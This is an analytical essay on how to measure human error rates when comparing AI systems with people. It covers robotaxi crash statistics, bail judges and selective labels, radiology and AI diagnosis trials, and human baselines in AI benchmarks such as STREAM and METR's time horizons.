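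By the end of September, according to Motorhead, the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles and been in 24 crashes, or about 12 per million miles. The newsletter points to a surge from 3 crashes a month in early summer to 9 in August and 6 in September. But mileage grew too, so the crash rate may well have fallen. If Tesla's July figure and the September figure count the same kind of miles, the rate dropped from 16–24 crashes per million miles before the July announcement to 9–11 afterward.

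Whether 12 per million is better or worse than human drivers depends on the baseline. It is more than three times the police-reported rate for Austin in the IIHS study (3.48), but far below the rate from the instrumented ride-hailing cars (64.9). It is about 28% above the national estimate that includes unreported crashes (9.4), a difference small enough to be chance. Nobody has published a reasonable-person review of Tesla's reports, so neither the newsletter's headline nor a claim that the robotaxis beat human drivers is well supported.

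The comparison is slightly clearer for injuries. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24, while people driving the same distance would have had four to seven at the Austin baseline. This is mildly encouraging for Tesla, but even if the cars were no safer than people, there would be a 1% to 7% chance of a count this low.

In three of the driverless crashes, an employee was steering the car remotely, usually because it had stopped or could not continue. Evaluators should include these crashes when comparing the whole service with human drivers, but not when comparing the software alone. If they leave the crashes out, they should still record that the software had failed to handle the situation.

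### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from Waymo, IIHS and other organizations have written rules for such studies, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation). The rules cover problems like those above, and one of the main recommendations is to reconcile differing crash-reporting standards.

The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one automated system goes 1 million miles between crashes against a human baseline of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a baseline of 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles farther between crashes than people do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

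According to Waymo, the checklist is being developed into an international standard. Regulators could then cite the standard when a company publishes a comparison that ignores road type or counts crashes by its own definition. Analysts could still reach different results under the standard, since Waymo and IIHS both draw on the checklist and their results for San Francisco differ by 55 percentage points. Waymo has published an assessment of how well its own research follows the checklist, but an outside assessment would be more credible.

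### What holds up, and what missing mileage hides

Waymo's rate of injury crashes is lower than the human rate under every reasonable choice of method. The overall reduction is 82% with the correction for unreported crashes, 74% without it and 81% in the IIHS study. The size of the reduction in all police-reportable crashes is less certain, but no plausible error in the IIHS filter would eliminate the reduction.

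Results for some crash types are also consistent. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections over 56.7 million miles, and the figure is the same in Waymo's latest data. IIHS found 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes. Jang, using data from all companies, found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

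Other results are less reliable. IIHS found a cyclist crash rate 19% above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes. Waymo's newer figures show 9 injury crashes with cyclists against 65 expected. IIHS also found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but this result could be due to chance.

The analyses of Waymo all use mileage supplied by the company, which is a weakness because outsiders have no federal mileage records to check it against. If Waymo had driven 10% fewer miles than it reported, its injury rate would be 0.74 instead of 0.67 and the reduction 80% instead of 82%. An error of that size would not change the conclusion.

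For other companies, even a rough comparison with human drivers is impossible without mileage data. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that a person might have reported to the police. Their crash rate would be twice the human average in the IIHS study if they drove 5 million miles, but half that average if they drove 20 million. Jang's method can show that a company's cars have an unusual mix of crashes, but not whether they crash too often.

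IIHS wants NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, with separate totals for driverless and supervised operation. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* reports that Waymo supports better reporting rules and that an industry association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation in Congress has stalled. Until companies have to publish their mileage, regulators cannot rank them by safety or tell whether a software update made one company's cars worse or whether a less careful company's cars crash more often than the people they replace.

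## Medicine and courts: human mistakes that are only partly observed

Unlike a car crash, a doctor's or judge's mistake can stay hidden, because the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. If a doctor sends a patient with chest pain home untested, a mild heart attack may never enter the records. If a judge jails a defendant until trial, nobody finds out whether he would have returned to court if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the right answers (labels) exist only for the patients whom doctors tested and the defendants whom judges released.

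Suppose a judge decides 1,000 bail cases. She releases 700 defendants, of whom 630 return for trial and 70 do not, and jails the other 300. Her mistakes are the 70 who didn't return, plus those among the 300 who would have returned if she had released them, a number nobody knows.

| Jailed defendants who would have returned | Judge's mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 300 | 70 | 7% |
| 150 of 300 | 220 | 22% |
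| 300 of 300 | 370 | 37% |

An AI system that made mistakes in 20% of these cases could be making nearly three times as many as the judge, or only slightly more than half as many. Its error rate would be just as hard to calculate as hers, because it would release some of the people she jailed.

Using released defendants to estimate what jailed ones would have done doesn't solve the problem, because judges notice things that databases don't record. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, mentions signs of remorse and gang tattoos. Suppose a judge releases young men who show remorse and jails those who don't. If 10% of the remorseful men miss their court date and 40% of the others would have, an algorithm trained on the released men that knows only their ages will put the risk at 10% for everyone. The judge will then seem to have jailed low-risk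 defendants for no reason.

The same difficulty affects most decisions that screen people in or out, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. It studies arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, including about 758,000 cases in which a judge had to decide on release. Within each courtroom and shift, cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date, then used it to make lenient judges' decisions stricter. In this invented example, each judge has 1,000 defendants.

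| | Released | Missed their court date |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 104 |
| Lenient judge's 900, minus the 100 whom the algorithm rates riskiest | 800 | 80 |

The strict judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient one and prevented 31 missed court dates. Jailing the 100 people the algorithm chose would have prevented 55. The algorithm chose from the 900 people the lenient judge released, and the court knows what each of them did, so the comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved.

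In simulations, the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

The method can only make decisions stricter, because if the algorithm recommended releasing someone whom even the lenient judge had jailed, there would be no outcome to check. The lenient judge had already used her own impressions to remove 100 people, so the last row of the table is evidence about a judge and an algorithm together, not an algorithm working alone.

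To get the figures of 24.7% and 41.9%, Kleinberg and colleagues had to use the records of released defendants to estimate how similar jailed defendants would have behaved. Those estimates could be wrong if judges saw things that the records omit, such as remorse or tattoos. Statisticians have not solved this problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only a range of possible answers when judges have information that the algorithm lacks.

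Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates, and a decision that serves another aim can look like a bad prediction. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies a more cautious test to the same data, using the method from Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024). The test is whether a judge who predicted risk accurately could have made the same choices, given any private information and any of a range of preferences. At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges made choices that could not be explained this way. These judges reacted too little to differences in risk between defendants.

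That is a much weaker claim than that the algorithm beats judges in general. At least five of the 25 judges were making systematic mistakes, and there is not enough data to tell whether the others were. Even this result depends on an assumption about which facts matter to judges apart from what they indicate about risk. If a judge is reluctant to jail defendants with young children, and such defendants miss court more often, she will seem to be misjudging their risk even if she is releasing them out of mercy.

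The algorithm in the New York study was also more complex than the risk tools most courts use. It combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine learning system of this general kind in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The more common tools are scores based on a few facts, such as age and criminal record. A review they cite put the accuracy of six pretrial tools between 0.64 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A court that bought one of these tools could not assume it would get the New York results.

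### A randomized trial in a bail court

An experiment can avoid part of the selective-labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random selection of cases, the judge saw the score and a recommendation to require cash bail or release the person without it. In the other cases, she decided without the score or recommendation.

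The researchers still could not calculate either error rate, but they could calculate the difference between them. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom *N* would behave well if released without bail. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups.

| | Released and behaved well | Released and did not | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 600 | 100 | 100 + (*N* − 600) |
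| Judge with the score | 630 | 90 | 90 + (*N* − 630) |

Whatever *N* is, the judge makes 40 fewer mistakes with the score, because *N* cancels out when we subtract one total from the other.

In the actual trial, which had about 1,900 cases in the interim data, the score made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong. It did change some of her decisions, which differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when she hadn't seen it and in 25% when she had.

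No defendants had their bail set by the score alone, so the researchers calculated upper and lower limits for how it would have performed. The score would have been wrong more often than the judge about missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it would have led to cash bail for too many people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

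This seems opposite to the New York result because the two studies measured different things. Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail constant and compared how well the judges and the algorithm chose whom to jail. In Dane County, the score was stricter than the judge. A tool that ranks defendants well can still make many mistakes if someone sets its threshold too low. A court could fix that by raising the threshold, but it would need to replace a tool that ranks people badly.

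*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. The other 10% did at least as well as the algorithm, which is a reason not to automate the decision for every judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between judges and algorithms have had mixed results, and that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on real decisions.

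### Radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

Researchers can avoid missing labels by testing people on old cases with known answers. But people may perform differently in a test than at work, as reactor crews may in a simulator.

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) in a laboratory. Each radiologist read some mammograms that he or she had once read in the clinic and a common set that none of the nine had seen. The researchers compared the laboratory decisions about which women needed more tests with the original clinic decisions. In the clinic, radiologists did significantly better on average and differed less from one another. An AI system that beat radiologists in a laboratory study might therefore not beat them in the clinic.

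Disease is also usually far more common in test sets than in real life. In North America, screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, while in a typical laboratory test half the images contain a target. This matters because people overlook things they rarely see. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, summarized in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, volunteers searched images for a target.

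| How often the target appeared | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% of images | 7% |
| 10% of images | 16% |
| 1% of images | 30% |

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing anything odd about the extra cases. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists, knowing it was a study, read all 100 in one laboratory session of about three hours.

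| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

An AI system that missed 20% of these cancers would look worse than radiologists when compared with the laboratory figure and better when compared with the clinic figure. Software with a fixed threshold doesn't miss a larger share of cancers just because they are rare, and a test set full of cancers doesn't show this advantage.

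Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways and there were only 50 cancers. But seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, so at least those seven were not too faint to see.

The hospital study and the one by Gur and colleagues are hard to reconcile. Radiologists who rarely see cancer probably become more reluctant to flag anything, so they miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms. Gur and colleagues counted both kinds of error, so fewer false alarms in the clinic could have outweighed the extra misses. But in the hospital study, the drop in false alarms was smaller than the rise in misses and could have been due to chance.

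The choice of cases may also have contributed. If a test set consists mostly of cancers that the clinic found, the clinic will score well on it. Evans and colleagues included some cancers that radiologists had missed a year or two earlier. Since nobody knows whether a laboratory result is too high or too low, evaluators can't apply a standard correction. Adding known cases to everyday work, as the hospital study did, is a better way to measure how often people miss things.

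### Doctors without their usual resources

In 2025, Microsoft reported that its AI system was four times as accurate as doctors at diagnosing difficult cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which a doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A language model responds using the full case, and invents plausible results for tests that the article doesn't mention. A second model grades the final diagnosis. Human doctors checked a sample of its grades and mostly agreed with them.

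| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Microsoft's system using o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| Microsoft's system using o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors worked only on the 56 newest cases, but this did not put them at a disadvantage, because the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set. Other choices in the study did disadvantage the doctors. All 21 were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they would have sent many of these patients to a specialist. They had no colleagues to consult, and the researchers told them not to use search engines or other online sources of medical information. The ban was sensible, because a search might have turned up the published case with its answer, but it meant that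 the AI systems were compared with generalists working from memory on cases chosen for their difficulty.

Nori and colleagues acknowledge all this, and ask whether AI should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital's whole team. The original hospital teams would score close to 100% by selection, because the journal could print an answer only if somebody had eventually worked it out. Neither 20% nor 100% measures how often doctors get a diagnosis wrong in ordinary practice. The study also included no healthy patients, so it could not measure how often the AI would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

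The gap is so large that the AI would probably still have outscored the doctors if they had been allowed textbooks. The study is good evidence that AI can diagnose hard cases better than an unaided generalist, and newer models are likely to do better still. However, a higher AI score would not make the measurement of human performance more accurate.

Studies that gave doctors more help found smaller gaps. Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, doctors with their usual reference sources scored 74% on written cases, those who also had GPT-4 scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These scores measure the quality of reasoning, so they can't be compared directly with Microsoft's percentages. The relevant facts had also been collected in advance, so the AI didn't have to work out what to ask.

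Other medical studies that Sánchez describes used different comparators again.

| Study | What the AI was compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's diagnostic exercise | Generalists working alone without reference sources | AI 80–85.5%, doctors 20% |
| GPT-4 trial | Doctors with their usual reference sources | AI 92%, doctors 74% |
| Diabetic eye disease, 900 patients | Accuracy targets set in advance | AI found 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of healthy patients |
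| Colonoscopy, 685 patients | Doctors doing the same procedure without AI | Growths found in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without |

The eye disease system is the only one in the table that made decisions in a real clinic without a specialist checking them, and its trial did not measure human performance. The system met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration, but meeting them doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes than an eye doctor.

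The timing of the human baseline measurement can also matter. In another colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterward. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI caused it, anyone who measures the baseline after AI arrives will underestimate what doctors could do before.

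### A trial of a whole screening process

The MASAI trial in Sweden avoided most of these problems by comparing two complete ways of running a breast-screening program. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one or the other. For half the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. For the other half, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

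The radiologists were doing their regular work, with their normal tools and the usual proportion of cancers. The researchers then waited to see which women developed cancer after a clear result and before their next screening. These interval cancers supply many of the missing labels, because a cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed can still show up later.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results in January.

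| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do in the AI group.

The trial mainly tested whether AI made screening worse. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it passed narrowly. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 41% of the time. The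 trial shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, and it may be better.

The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is stronger, but its value to patients is less certain. The share of cancers found at screening is:

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, screening found 6.4 of the 7.95 known cancers per 1,000 women, or 80.5%. Without AI, there were only 6.76 known cancers per 1,000 women. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so the group without AI probably had about one more per 1,000 women that nobody had found by the end of the trial. Some of these would have become dangerous later, so finding them early is a benefit. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure how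 often this happened, or whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

Interval cancers are also an imperfect count of human mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no sign of cancer in 69% of cases. If the same was true in Sweden, a perfect reader could have caught only about 29 of the 93 interval cancers in the group without AI.

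MASAI is strong evidence for using AI to assist radiologists, and for replacing the second radiologist in most cases. It does not show that AI can replace both, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also does not separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of the marks on the images. The human baseline would be different in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

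The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* included the version of the software that MASAI used. That version gave the top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45% of the interval cancers. These results suggest that if the software worked alone and recalled only women with the top score, it would catch many cancers that radiologists miss, but would also miss about one in eight of those they find.

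It would also raise far more false alarms. The 44% drop in reading implies that about 12% of mammograms in the AI group were still read twice, while an interim analysis found that radiologists recalled only 2.2% of women for more tests. Recalling everyone with a top score would therefore bring back about five times as many women. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more cancers.

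Even a partial replacement, in which AI clears the low-risk mammograms and radiologists read the rest, would need its own trial. If the Norwegian figures apply to Sweden, radiologists found cancer in only about one in 1,000 of the mammograms that scored 1 to 9. People tend to miss cancers that rare, so the loss from removing the radiologist might be small, but MASAI cannot show how small. To find out, researchers would have to let AI clear some women's mammograms with no radiologist involved, then wait two years or more to see who developed cancer.

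## Human baselines in tests of AI models

AI developers and outside evaluators test models on tasks with known answers, and often report how well people do on the same tasks. Because the answers are known, people's mistakes on these tasks are easier to count than those of doctors and judges. But whoever runs the test also chooses who takes it, what tools they may use and how they are rewarded for trying hard, and each choice can raise or lower the human score.

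As with calculated error probabilities, whether it is cautious to underrate people depends on how the result is used. Many of these tests check whether a model could help someone cause serious harm. If bored experts do badly, the developer may overstate that risk, which is a cautious error. But the same low human score would make replacing experts with the model look safer than it is.

### How evaluators make a baseline

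| Step | What can make people look worse | What can make people look better |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Using students or online workers because they are cheap | Relying on volunteers who expect to do well |
| Screening for skill | Accepting any related degree | Keeping only the top scorers on a qualifying test |
| Training | Leaving people to learn an unfamiliar interface during the test | Letting them practice on near copies of the questions |
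| Pay | A flat fee per task, which rewards rushing | Large bonuses for accuracy that the real job doesn't offer |
| Time limit | Too little time to check an answer | An hour for a decision that gets two minutes at work |
| Tools | No search engine, colleagues or usual software | An AI assistant, which makes the result a team score |
| Scoring | Rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format | Reporting only the best person's score |
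| Giving up | Counting every abandoned task as an error | Leaving abandoned tasks out |

The factors in the last two rows can change the result even after testing has finished. Suppose people make 100 attempts, of which 60 are right, 15 are wrong and 25 end when the person gives up. The human error rate is 40% if evaluators count giving up as failure, and 20% (15 of 75) if they leave those attempts out. Both figures could mislead a company that wants to replace safety reviewers, because a reviewer who is unsure can often pass the case to a colleague. Evaluators should record these referrals as a separate outcome and let the AI system refer cases too.

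When several people answer each question, the human baseline depends on how their answers are scored. If five reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority is right 84% of the time, and at least one is right 99.8% of the time. An AI system that scored 80% would beat the average reviewer but score below the panel's majority vote. The right baseline depends on whether one person or a panel makes the decision at work.

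### What developers should report under STREAM

Readers can spot these problems only if the developer describes the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for tests of whether models have dangerous chemical or biological knowledge, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard covers the reports that companies publish with new models. Most of its requirements have a minimum level and a stricter level for full credit.

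| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many took part, and their qualifications | How the evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their results | A suitable summary, such as the average score | The statistical uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Their conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated people, time actually spent, and any problems during the test |
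| If there is no human baseline: why | A brief reason | Supporting details, such as the estimated cost |
| If there is no human baseline: what replaces it | Another point of comparison, such as experts' views on what score would be worrying | Why that comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The developer has to include the details of a human baseline in the model report, even if another organization tested the people and published the results.

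McCaslin and colleagues include invented examples of good reporting. In one, 15 experts score 62% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would be above the average but still inside that interval. The experts have eight hours and internet access without AI tools, and are paid $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score. The microbiologists among them score 71.2% on questions in their specialty and 58.3% on another topic. If they would normally pass questions on that other topic to a colleague, the overall average understates how well a real team would do.

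STREAM has two gaps for anyone considering replacing people with AI. Its baseline requirements don't specifically mention people who give up, although developers should report signs of poor motivation. It also accepts the absence of a human baseline when earlier models already score far above experts. That is reasonable in a test for dangerous knowledge, where another expert score would add little, but not when the model will take over the experts' work, because that decision depends on how often the experts fail at it. STREAM also grades only how well developers describe their tests, so a report could earn full credit for openly describing a poor sample of people.

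### What three model reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's creators, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), later compared the standard with the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available.

Of the 23 requirements, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, but far fewer were met for any single test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 requirements that applied to one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any Gemini test. None of the three companies gave an example question, fully explained how it had drawn out the model's best performance, or said which results would have changed its conclusions.

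Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores, although other researchers had published some. When Reed and colleagues added those scores, Gemini scored higher than human experts on three tests and about the same on the other three. Readers of the original report could see that Gemini had improved, but not that it had reached the level of experts.

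One of those added comparisons could mislead because the human experts took a harder version of the test than the model did. On this virology test, Gemini had to pick one answer to each question, while the experts had to identify every correct answer. Another model, o3, scored 59% on the single-answer version and 44% on the harder one, though the two versions also had slightly different questions. These scores suggest that the mismatch alone could put a model about 15 points ahead of an equally good expert.

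For the virology test, OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no confidence intervals for their models, while Google DeepMind reported confidence intervals but no human scores. No report gave both, which readers need to judge whether a gap between the model and the experts could be due to chance.

The review covered three reports, all published before the standard, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The review therefore can't show how well companies describe their human baselines today.

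### How METR times people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human performance to measure how difficult a task is. It times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, estimated it by fitting a curve to each model's results:

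chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes people, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of succeeding on tasks that take people two hours, though it may finish them much faster.

For most tasks longer than a minute, METR hired professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It kept 286 of about 460 attempts at the main set of tasks. It discarded the rest because the person had failed or because of another problem, such as use of a banned AI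 tool.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours. For 21 of the 97 tasks in this set, METR had no usable human success and estimated the time instead. In another group of tasks, everyone had about eight hours to get the best result they could, and a model had to match the average score of people who had used that time. In March 2026, when METR had about 230 tasks, it was still combining measured and estimated times (METR, 2026).

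Leaving out failures makes people look faster than they are. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after four, METR would record a two-hour task, although half the people could not do it in twice that time. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. This increased the estimated task lengths and raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

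The human participants also had reasons to give up. METR encouraged them to abandon tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and reviewers saw some participants quit tasks that seemed within their ability. Someone seeking a speed bonus could earn more by moving on to an easier task. If METR applied its formula to the participants' success rates, their horizon would be only about an hour, but METR doesn't present this as a human result because it wasn't trying to measure how often people succeed. In a discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one writer concluded that Claude had roughly caught up with METR's human participants, but that this did not make it better than software engineers with proper incentives.

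Unfamiliarity with the code, by contrast, makes people look slower. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors five real problems from METR's own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that took a contractor five hours might therefore take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. The AI models' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares the time horizon with the work of a new hire or freelancer. However, a company that automates code review may be replacing people who have known the code for years.

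The choice of people for the baseline affects the trend less than it affects any single horizon. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a model is as good as a particular group of workers.

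The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

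Safety work also requires much higher reliability than the 50% success rate used for these horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than those at 50%. If the same curve held at higher success rates, a model would reach 99% only on tasks about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon, so a ten-hour horizon would shrink to about three minutes. This figure is only an illustration, because METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

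An average can hide a useful pattern, however. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a company could tell in advance which tasks the AI would do reliably, it could give the AI only those.

### METR's November 2026 results

AI has improved quickly since those first measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that progress was rapid but becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

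According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Safety reviewers often do both kinds of work, such as checking whether a program runs correctly and judging whether an unusual request makes sense.

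Some critics think the gap between tests and real work is very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons, estimated from models' scores on a broader index, with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios don't directly measure METR's error, because the companies' tasks and definitions of success may differ from METR's. But they are a good reason for employers to test an AI system on the work they want it to do.

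### One good answer and consistent answers

People and models can have the same average score but differ in how consistently they get a question right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of 18 models with 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

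| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in a group | 100% |
| Right consistently across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The bottom row shows that these models do not reliably answer every kind of question in the test, although the middle row would suggest that they have mastered them all. Simple arithmetic explains much of the drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get four consecutive answers right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

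The test does not show that people are more consistent than models, because it scored only models for consistency. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that most people can solve without special knowledge, but people occasionally make mistakes even on easy tasks, such as adding up a restaurant bill. If people were right 95% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would get all four variants of a question right only 81% of the time, which is below the average for the top five models.

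The choice of questions also favors people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it in at least one of four tries, and they did not select questions for being hard for people. This method is good for finding weaknesses in AI, but a human score on these questions would not fairly show how people and AI compare on easy tasks in general.

To measure human consistency in the same way, researchers would have to give each person all four variants and repeat them. This is harder with people than with models, because a person may remember an earlier answer, while a model can start each try with no memory of the last. Spreading the questions over several weeks and mixing them with other work would help. It would also capture the slips people make when tired or bored, which a single short session could miss.

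### From test scores to reviewers at work

Companies can use AI to review code, flag security incidents or approve the actions of other AI systems. An AI that scores higher than people on a benchmark won't necessarily make fewer mistakes than the employees who do these jobs now. Suppose a company is thinking of replacing its code reviewers with AI.

| | Serious flaws missed | Sound changes wrongly flagged |
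|---|---|---|
| AI on a benchmark | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Contractors on the benchmark | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| AI at the company, with the same error rates | 5 of 50 | 995 of 9,950 |
| The company's own reviewers | 3 of 50 | 100 of 9,950 |

The AI misses half as many flaws as the contractors. But the company's reviewers know the code better, so replacing them with the AI would let through five serious flaws instead of three and hold up about ten times as many sound changes. If the reviewers instead missed 25 of the 50 flaws, because they approve changes all day and rarely see a serious one, the AI would be far safer. The benchmark results would be the same in both cases, because the benchmark didn't test the company's own reviewers.

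The company could measure how often its reviewers miss flaws by adding known flaws to ordinary reviews, as researchers did with old mammograms in a hospital, and removing them before any reach customers. It could also stage incidents to measure how often its security staff miss them.

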